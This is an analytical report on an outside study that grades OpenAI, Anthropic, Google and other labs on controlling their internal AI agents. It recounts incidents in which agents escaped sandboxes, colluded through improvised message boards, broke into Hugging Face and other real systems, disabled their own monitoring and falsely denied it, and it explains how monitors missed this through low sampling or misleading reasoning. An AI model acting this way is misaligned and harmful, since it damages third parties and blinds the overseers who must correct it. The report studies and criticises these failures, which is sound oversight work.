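METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and the companies then decided which of the non-public evidence could appear in the public report. They would probably not have taken part without some such arrangement. The public can therefore read METR's conclusions but has to trust METR about some of the evidence.

Guidelight's scorers were in the same position as any other reader, but they also had to score each company separately, while METR's main conclusions are about the four companies together. If monitoring varied in quality, the scorers needed to know which companies did it better, and the private reports may well include that information. METR's work therefore supports the general picture behind the grades better than it supports the ranking.

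The scorers had no comparable evidence for xAI, which is absent from METR's report, so xAI's scores depend more heavily on what the company has published about itself. Its absence doesn't show that it lacks any of the six practices, because a company may decline an invitation, or never receive one, for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

METR could also infer more from missing evidence than Guidelight could. It counted "noteworthy absence of evidence" among its sources, meaning things it would have expected to see if a risk were real but did not. That inference is reasonable for someone who has read the internal records, but an outside reader can't safely draw it from a missing document.

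METR's independence has limits. Donors fund it, but it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models. It also needs the companies' goodwill to be let back in for the next assessment. This could give METR a reason to soften its conclusions, but it still reported the unflattering finding that agents at the companies it assessed could plausibly start operating without permission.

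### Outside assessments after the cut-off

METR had planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December, its home page listed no second Frontier Risk Report. The page listed other work, including an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, a study of Anthropic alone, and a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

The terms of access have also changed. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic on 20 October, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. It redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

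Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had much greater access for this study, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

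The November study is the better of the two reviews, even though it has redactions and the October review has none. The October review has none partly because its reviewers had seen so little. Assessors with more access have more to report that a company will want to keep secret. But the redactions in the November study also meant that readers who might have disputed METR's interpretation could not see the material it was based on.

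Anthropic argues that outside evaluators are useful because some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or competitors if published. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should have expertise in assessing advanced models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Guidelight's co-founder Adler, who discloses equity in OpenAI, would not meet the equity condition as an evaluator of OpenAI.

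Besides the evaluator METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If the others carry out that pledge at different speeds, a second round of grades will have to compare companies on very unequal evidence, a problem the August study already had with xAI.

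## What did the study find at OpenAI?

Guidelight gave OpenAI a C+, tied with Anthropic for the highest grade in the study, based on an average score of 2.50 out of 5. OpenAI scored 3 for logging, monitor efficacy and its containment plan, and 2 for the other three practices. It beat the average of the other four companies on every practice, but the margins varied widely.

| Practice | OpenAI's score | Average of the other four companies |
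|---|---|---|
| Logging | 3 | 1.5 |
| Monitor efficacy | 3 | about 1.3 |
| Gated actions | 2 | 1.5 |
| Circuit-breaking | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third-party review | 2 | about 1.8 |
| Containment plan | 3 | about 0.8 |

OpenAI's largest lead is on containment, where it earned half of the six points that the five companies scored between them. This is odd at first sight, because OpenAI had published no formal containment plan. Guidelight gave the credit mostly for conduct, since OpenAI had actually paused workloads and described its steps, according to Scott, in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*

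### The public evidence for each score

OpenAI's 99.9% logging figure covers only internal coding traffic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post dated 18 August 2026, that it had not applied its monitoring to all the training runs and other work in which models used tools. A 3 seems about right for a company that monitors one large kind of work very closely and others much less.

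There is less evidence on how well the monitors work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a more realistic test than March's staged sabotage. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods, and the model turned out to be too persistent. In one case, staff had told it to share its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the rules of its benchmark required entrants to post theirs on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results publicly.

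OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. It then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the company published no catch rate, and the severity ratings were its own. In one case it rated as low severity, the model tried to get into other employees' workspaces without a good reason, which many security teams would rate higher.

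OpenAI's score of 2 for gated actions fits its record. Its coding agent, Codex, offers customers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines steps that need elevated permissions and can block them or ask the user to confirm. In March, OpenAI was still only planning such gates for its own agents. After Guidelight's cut-off, it disclosed that it had not applied auto-review to the tests that led to July's intrusion at Hugging Face. When it later ran auto-review on records of those tests, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

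The monitor for the long-running model can pause a session by itself, which partly counts as circuit-breaking. But the user, who usually wants the task finished, then decides whether to resume. In late August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt many agents at once by finding and stopping every test of a given type across the company.

OpenAI stood out least on third-party review, because METR's Frontier Risk Report had also covered three other companies. After the July intrusion, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, alongside the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. This work was useful, but it covered a single incident and its results came out too late for the study to count them.

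The board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also has a safety committee. In September, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that the nonprofit might not be exercising the independent oversight promised in OpenAI's restructuring. Even a diligent committee would be part of OpenAI, so it could not replace an outside reviewer.

### How OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, took login credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model did most of this. Around 700 agents took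 part, according to Not For Private Gain.

The first signs of trouble had come more than six weeks earlier, during training runs in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. OpenAI reported in its technical account of the incident that an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board in late May, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. The first note dates from 12 May, so the team noticed within about two weeks.

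One team noticed that the agents were colluding, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not understand what was going on. This differs from The Washington Post's 10 August account, in which staff did not notice the collusion for weeks. A company can add a monitor to detect what it has been missing, but it is harder to make sure that what one team sees reaches the people who can stop a run.

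On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked the service offline. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service down, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew of, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response still did not know about the message board, which the on-call staff had learned of after the first alert.

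Agents were on the internet again by 8 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert, about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, led staff to the agents. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

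Once OpenAI took an alert seriously, it connected the two cases in about a day and told the public a day later. The delay came before that, with the first breach at Hugging Face coming 14 days after the alert of 27 June and the next alert, on 19 July, coming eight days after the breach. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the agents returned to the internet eleven days before the alert that exposed them, not four days before, as early accounts said.

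OpenAI accepts some of the blame for this. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It admitted fault more plainly in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote that they "should have".

During these tests, OpenAI did not run the AI monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, and an attack is much easier to detect once a monitor's makers have studied it. A warning a day or two before the breach would also have come after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Those alerts, from OpenAI's ordinary security tools, had already given it two chances to stop the agents, but it had no rule for how to respond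 to them.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. But the agents had already begun passing notes in May, during training runs unrelated to hacking, and the first agent to leave one was looking for a missing data file. The concern about internal agents therefore extends beyond dangerous tests.

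Guidelight's scorers could have known the outline of these events. OpenAI had admitted the intrusion four weeks before the cut-off, and on 18 August *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new details of what the agents had done beforehand. OpenAI's full report, which included the on-call staff's decision of 27 June, appeared on 26 August, eight days after the cut-off and too late to affect the grades.

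### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI described its main new safeguards on 18 August, the last day on which evidence could count, so the scorers had no chance to see how well the safeguards worked. The Office of Rep. Lieu had published news of one of the pauses on 10 August.

Right after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through their tools. It then decided case by case what could restart. It also suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

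OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have cyberattack abilities that its own rules class as "critical". It began requiring its strictest security for any work involving Astra, and a significant number of those projects were still paused on 18 August because they did not yet meet the standard. Scott reports that Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

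OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. In the new system, small detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word it produces). They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators that read the available reasoning and the full sequence of actions.

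OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A job running on 1,000 chips would thus need the equivalent of about 200 more to monitor it. That is a lot of computing power to devote to safety, and it gives the company a lasting reason to narrow the coverage once people think less about what happened in July. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did, unless OpenAI kept publishing figures.

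OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects something of concern. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People still have to carry out the pause, so it is not automatic. But pausing is now the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

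On 11 July, the agents went from first extracting secrets from a Hugging Face server to sharing working credentials in 26 minutes, so a pause after an hour would have been too late to prevent that theft. They then took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on a single machine to administrator access across several clusters. A pause within the hour would have prevented most of that, provided somebody answered the page. OpenAI said after the cut-off that it was working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

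### Does a record of pausing count as a plan?

Guidelight understandably credited OpenAI's pauses under containment. Within a few months, OpenAI repeatedly interrupted its work, first with the long-running model and then with its training runs and Astra. This showed that it could stop its own models and was willing to do so even when the work was valuable. An impressive plan that it had never used would have given outsiders less evidence, because plans are easy to write and to abandon.

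A record of pauses includes only the occasions when OpenAI decided to stop, so it would not have shown the company's decision to carry on on 27 June. A containment plan might have required a halt whenever agents communicated across separate runs. The on-call staff would then have had no decision to make, or would at least have had to justify an exception.

OpenAI had already named loss of control as a danger and had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On 26 August, OpenAI announced that it was adding a protocol for misaligned models to the response plan. The protocol will specify which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination among agents, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. A containment plan should settle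 much the same things, and OpenAI was still working them out a week after Guidelight had stopped collecting evidence.

Preparation might also have helped with the shutdown in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models involved had been shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had found only after the others. A list of running models made in advance might have included that version.

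A 2 for containment would have been easier to defend than a 3. It would have lowered OpenAI's average to 2.33, which is still a C+ on the usual grade-point scale. If the scorers had also known about 27 June and taken a point off for circuit-breaking, the average would have been 2.17, about halfway between a C and a C+, and the overall grade might have dropped.

### Incidents that OpenAI disclosed later

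More cases came out in the autumn. In September, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) described how OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. In late May, some of the agents began posing as one of the site's administrators. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. If so, OpenAI knew about the wiki while Guidelight was grading the company on a public record that left the case out.

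Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Those older cases aren't evidence against the safeguards in place in August, but they show how incomplete the public record was during the study. The number partly reflects how hard OpenAI looked, since after the intrusion it searched the records of millions of past training and test sessions for misbehaviour.

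On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, which are more relevant to the new safeguards because they were recent. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

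This is a serious weakness even if the agent has no hostile aim. OpenAI's August safeguards depend on monitors that keep running, and an agent can apparently switch off part of the monitoring because it seems to be in the way. Training the agents to be less stubborn may help. A firmer remedy would be a gate that blocks any change to the monitoring until someone other than the agent and its user approves it, and that logs the request where the agent cannot edit it. Guidelight had given OpenAI only a 2 for gated actions, among other practices.

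## What did the study find at Anthropic?

Anthropic also received a C+ with an average of 2.50, but its scores were distributed very differently from OpenAI's. Guidelight gave it a 3 on five practices (logging, monitor efficacy, gated actions, circuit-breaking and third-party review) and a 0 for its containment plan. Anthropic had or shared the top score on every practice except containment, where the other four companies averaged 1.5.

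A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no implemented control safeguards at Anthropic. Much of the newer evidence comes from the company's Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic published the second, a 186-page report, on 14 August 2026, four days before Guidelight's cut-off.

### What Anthropic's monitors cover

Anthropic runs two monitors over records of its internal AI use, both versions of its model Claude. One reads only the monitored model's output, while the other also reads the prompt. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, sets out how much of each kind of traffic the monitors check.

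| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent set-ups | Output only | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

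Despite the 25% figure, roughly half of the text that passes through the common agent set-ups reaches the second monitor at some point, presumably because each prompt repeats earlier parts of the session. A further stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for Anthropic's control researchers to read.

A 3 for logging seems reasonable on these figures. Anthropic monitors the ordinary work of its agents fairly closely and the rest very little. It admits that its monitoring doesn't cover all agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it. It left the details of those weaknesses out of the public version so that they wouldn't end up in search engines or training data. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how bad the weaknesses are.

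The 50 weekly cases don't show how many the monitors miss. A better test came in February and March, when the METR researcher working inside Anthropic spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, which implies that others were still open about five months later. Anthropic can earn credit for monitor efficacy from an exercise like this, even though the results were unflattering.

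The same exercise helps explain why Anthropic got a 3 for third-party review while OpenAI got a 2. Anthropic's policy also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trust had not done so for the August report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Access to the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, is a gated action that two people must approve. The Risk Report lists ten security controls, including this one, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six. It designed these protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, and explicitly not against sophisticated insiders. An internal agent with an engineer's access is in some ways closer to an insider than to an outside thief.

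Blocking a single dangerous action is a gate, so it would not justify the 3 for circuit-breaking without some way of halting many agents at once. Circuit-breaking also depends on reliable flags, and Anthropic disclosed that another of its safeguards had produced none for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate its models' answers worked without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The danger was misuse by people, not by agents, but a circuit breaker that relied on such a record would have had no flags to act on.

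### An unmonitored agent

The Risk Report also describes an accident during routine work. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use or scanning it with its offline monitors. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

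Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this, and deliberate sabotage would have looked the same from outside.

Anthropic says it has since added blocks that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. But when the Risk Report appeared, the company's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The accident is stronger evidence about the practices Guidelight graded than the summer's better-known intrusions are, because nobody had removed safeguards for a test.

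### The four test incidents

Anthropic disclosed three intrusions on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. In each case, it had given Claude a security exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all the exercises.

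In the earliest case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database.

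Anthropic's monitoring caught none of this at the time. The company began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own intrusion, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. The office complains that the earliest incident, then thought to date from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, about seven months later. Two of the three affected organisations in the first disclosure had not noticed anything either when Anthropic contacted them, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports.

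The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same target four times, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents took place in the kind of traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. If Anthropic sampled whole runs at that rate, it had about a 1.4% chance of picking at least one of the seven. The chance is higher if it sampled individual requests, since a long run contains many. In a run with 500 requests, for example, the chance of checking at least one is about 63%, though that request might be harmless.

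Anthropic's later searches were much broader. In the first, an AI agent looked for cases in 141,006 evaluation runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the January intrusion. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. So Anthropic had kept the records it needed but failed to read them until another company's accident prompted it to.

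### What Anthropic concluded about its models

In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

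Anthropic's new explanation is that the models reasoned in a biased way, interpreting the evidence to justify continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their task. The company tested this by restarting the models partway through the original runs and changing the evidence they saw. When it made the real internet easier to recognise, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence by itself were also much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system.

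The other models did somewhat better. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped its attack, but this looks like luck, because it kept attacking in most of the repeated runs.

Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that Claude had concealed its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its task. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. That seems plausible for attacks on outsiders, but a reckless agent can also do harm during an ordinary task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

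Anthropic checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had examined in depth. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A new set of offline monitors that read the model's reasoning caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

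METR had seen agents' dependence on written reasoning as a reason to think monitors would work. The Mythos 5 case weakens that argument because the model's reasoning was readable but misleading. A monitor could guard against this by judging the model's actions separately from its explanation of them, but Anthropic's broadest monitoring in August covered only what the model wrote.

### Why the risk estimate rose to "low"

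In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for" earlier models, and in August it raised the rating to "low". The rating covers catastrophic harm from a model that deliberately abuses its access within an organisation, for example by altering the results of safety research. It excludes honest mistakes, so it doesn't cover the deleted jobs if Anthropic's explanation is right.

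The Risk Report breaks the risk down into the probability of misaligned behaviour, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying them gives the expected harm. Control mainly affects the last factor. If safeguards stop 90% of the harm instead of 95%, the share that gets through doubles, and so does the expected harm.

Anthropic argues that this share is small for reversible harms because a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, some attempts would fall where monitors look, and the company would detect at least one and deal with the problem. The argument is much stronger for kinds of traffic that are monitored more heavily. If each attempt is a single request and a monitor checks 25% of requests, three attempts give it a better-than-even chance of checking at least one. If it checks 0.2%, the same chance takes about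 350 attempts. In both cases, the monitor must also recognise the attempt when it checks one.

thezvi makes the same objection less formally, asking how Anthropic can be sure it would notice serious misalignment when it had overlooked real intrusions in its own tests. The post overstates the case by treating all 141,006 runs as having open internet access, since Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained it. But the objection doesn't depend on that number.

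Anthropic thought this argument probably still supported a rating of "very low", but raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, the main cause was the AI Security Institute's separate tests of Mythos 5 in July. The institute ran one exercise 122 times across several models, and agents acted against real targets in ten of those runs. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also wiped evidence of their actions, which is more worrying than anything Anthropic found in its own four incidents.

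Anthropic published the Risk Report before reading the institute's transcripts. Raising the estimate without knowing the details was the cautious choice, and even thezvi, who disputes several of the arguments, agrees with the result.

### Is the zero for containment fair?

Guidelight gave Anthropic a zero for the last step in its argument, in which the company deals with a problem it has detected. The Risk Report describes monitoring, sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment) and blocking. The score was reportedly zero because the report does not name limiting a model's deployment as a possible response to a control incident.

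Sandboxing and blocking contain agents in the everyday sense, but a company applies them to every agent, whether or not it has misbehaved. They don't determine what happens to a model after someone catches it subverting control. Staff would still have to decide whether it could keep writing the company's code.

Anthropic revised its general policy in April to make clear that it remains free to pause development "in any circumstances" in which it considers a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). The main headings of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force when Guidelight graded the company, cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, but not containment. The freedom to pause is useful, but it comes with no set trigger, no named person who must act and no condition for switching the model back on.

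"Not implemented" is therefore a fair reading of the public record on the plan itself. It looks harsher beside OpenAI's score of 3, because OpenAI had no formal plan either and earned its credit mostly by pausing work. Anthropic had also paused its internal cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models. But its post describing these pauses, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, appeared on 31 August, 13 days too late to count.

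Before the cut-off, the public could see that Anthropic was willing to hold models back. It had kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability, and it planned to use a stronger model, which it calls Model 2, only internally. These decisions protect the public from a model but leave it available inside the company, where a containment plan would have to apply. They are weak grounds for a higher score. Still, a 1 would have been defensible and would have put Anthropic alone in first place. The three-point gap between the two companies probably overstates the difference in how ready they were to stop a model.

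### Pauses since the study

Anthropic's August post addresses several weaknesses acknowledged in the Risk Report. The company extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its leading models, and began building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also added a new blocking monitor to its higher-risk training. A model that lost rewards whenever the monitor blocked it might learn to hide from the monitor, and Anthropic says it modified the monitor to avoid this.

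Some training environments were to stay paused until someone had reviewed them by hand. A containment plan also needs a condition for restarting, but this one applies to a set of training tasks, not to a model that has misbehaved. Anthropic does not appear to have published a containment plan by early December.

Anthropic did announce a much larger pause on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

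The delay may well make the next model safer, but that model does not exist yet. A containment plan is for a model that is already running, perhaps in thousands of copies with access to the company's code, and the company cannot choose when it will need the plan. The delay leaves existing models in use and does not commit Anthropic to restricting one that tries to disable a monitor. Amodei also announced that the company will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. This is closer to a containment plan because Anthropic has set the rule in advance, but the wait begins when a model is new, regardless of what the model has done.

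## What did the study find at Google?

Google received a D+ with an average of 1.50, one point below OpenAI and Anthropic. It scored 2 for its containment plan, between OpenAI's 3 and Anthropic's 0. Its average across six practices gives a total of nine points, so its other five scores add up to seven, an average of 1.4. Google can't have matched the two leaders on monitor efficacy, because they earned about six of the eight points that all five companies scored on that practice.

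Guidelight scores implementation, and Google hadn't shown that most of its AI Control Roadmap was in place. That explains why Google's grade seems at odds with the roadmap, which Guidelight judged to be the most specific forward-looking document on control from any company.

### The AI Control Roadmap

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, published the roadmap on 18 June 2026, two months before Guidelight's cut-off. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) compare the approach to that of a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can always brake. Google plans to expand an agent's permissions gradually, as its verified behaviour justifies doing so.

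The work starts with a list of ways an agent could do harm. Google treats an untrusted agent like a rogue employee who already has access to the office, and it borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' techniques. Breaking an attack into small steps gives monitors something to look for before any harm occurs, and staff can use the same list to run drills.

Google's monitors are trusted AI models that review an agent's reasoning, plans and actions, and can block harmful actions. Google measures the results by coverage (the share of traffic monitored), recall (the share of misbehaviour caught) and response time. These measures are most useful together, because even a monitor with high recall misses misbehaviour in traffic it doesn't cover.

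Google intends to tighten these safeguards as its models improve. It has defined four levels of detection, based on how well a model can evade monitoring, and three levels of prevention and response, based on how much harm the model could do. For today's models, monitors read the written reasoning, and staff can deal with minor, reversible mistakes afterwards. For more capable models, Google expects to analyse behaviour more closely, perhaps inspect the model's inner workings, and block the most dangerous actions.

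Shah and Flynn give no calendar dates for these steps because each depends on what the models can do. That is sensible, since a deadline two years away could turn out to be far too late. But outsiders can't tell whether Google has fallen behind unless it publishes the level each model has reached.

Deciding the level is also difficult, since a model that is good at hiding its reasoning might hide that ability too. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes some of Google's work on this problem. It covers tests of a model's stealth and its awareness of its situation, and a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without writing it down. The measure concerns the model's architecture, so it should be harder for a model to manipulate than a behavioural test.

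### What Google had in place by the cut-off

| Part of the plan | What Google had described by 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitors that review agents' work afterwards | A prototype that had analysed a million coding tasks |
| Monitors built into internal agents | In use, with coverage and quality still improving |
| Real-time response | A live monitor for one agent, Gemini Spark |
| Monitoring without readable reasoning | Research, plus related tools against misuse by users |
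| Coverage, recall and response time | Chosen as measures, with no figures in Google's summaries |

The prototype reads records of coding agents' work and passes suspicious cases to people. According to Shah and Flynn, most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to finish a task. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* lists this finding among its main points.

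The finding matches what METR saw at Google and the three other companies in its exercise, and it probably holds for most misbehaviour today. It is weaker evidence about rare, deliberate sabotage, because an agent trying to avoid the monitor would be less likely to be flagged. Innocent mistakes can still do damage, and Shah and Flynn cite unintentional data deletion as an example of what Google can respond to with its live monitor for Gemini Spark.

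By July, the work had gone beyond a prototype. Shah and Farquhar wrote that their team and Google's security teams had integrated monitoring into agents the company uses internally. Guidelight could have counted this, but the statement doesn't give the share of agents or sessions monitored, so a scorer would have had trouble justifying a high mark. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published coverage figures, so people could at least argue about whether their coverage was good enough.

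Google's monitoring may well be better than its grade suggests, though the company declined to comment on protocols it hasn't disclosed. According to Shah and Flynn, Google constantly measures coverage, recall and response time, so it could publish those figures, perhaps with a short account of how it calculated them. If they were good, this would be an easy way to earn a better grade. But Google would have an obvious reason to keep bad figures private, and outsiders can't tell whether the figures are good or bad.

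Google is also leaving some methods for later that a competitor already uses. In August, OpenAI described detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token. Google has used similar detectors, which it calls probes, to defend against people who misuse its models. Shah and Farquhar call probes "quite a complex change in production" because they affect so many parts of Google's systems. That experience should make it easier for Google to extend probes to its own agents, but the roadmap lists inspecting a model's inner workings as something Google may need later.

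### Should a detailed plan earn credit?

Most companies' plans for controlling AI have been too vague for anyone to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the companies' safety policies, found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically described open research questions instead. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

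Google used to write this way too. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute quoted Google's policy, under which "additional mitigations may be warranted" once a model could reason effectively in ways that nobody could monitor. The institute found no control safeguards in place at Google. The roadmap is a big improvement on that wording. It defines levels, explains what should change between them and names the quantities to measure. A journalist or a regulator can ask Google next year what its recall is, and an employee who thinks the company is moving too slowly can point to a published commitment.

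*Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google published the roadmap partly to help other companies deal with the threat of rogue agents. A smaller developer could copy the list of threats without repeating the research. A study that ignores plans altogether gives companies little reason to share this kind of work.

The argument against giving credit for a plan is that it stops nothing today. An agent that tries to copy a model's files tomorrow will face only the safeguards Google has built by then. Plans also take much less work to produce than safeguards. If a good document could earn the same marks as a working monitor, a company under pressure to improve its grade would hire people to write plans before it hired engineers to build safeguards.

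The roadmap deserves less credit because it has no dates. Google could make up for this by reporting the level of every major model it uses internally and the safeguards around each one.

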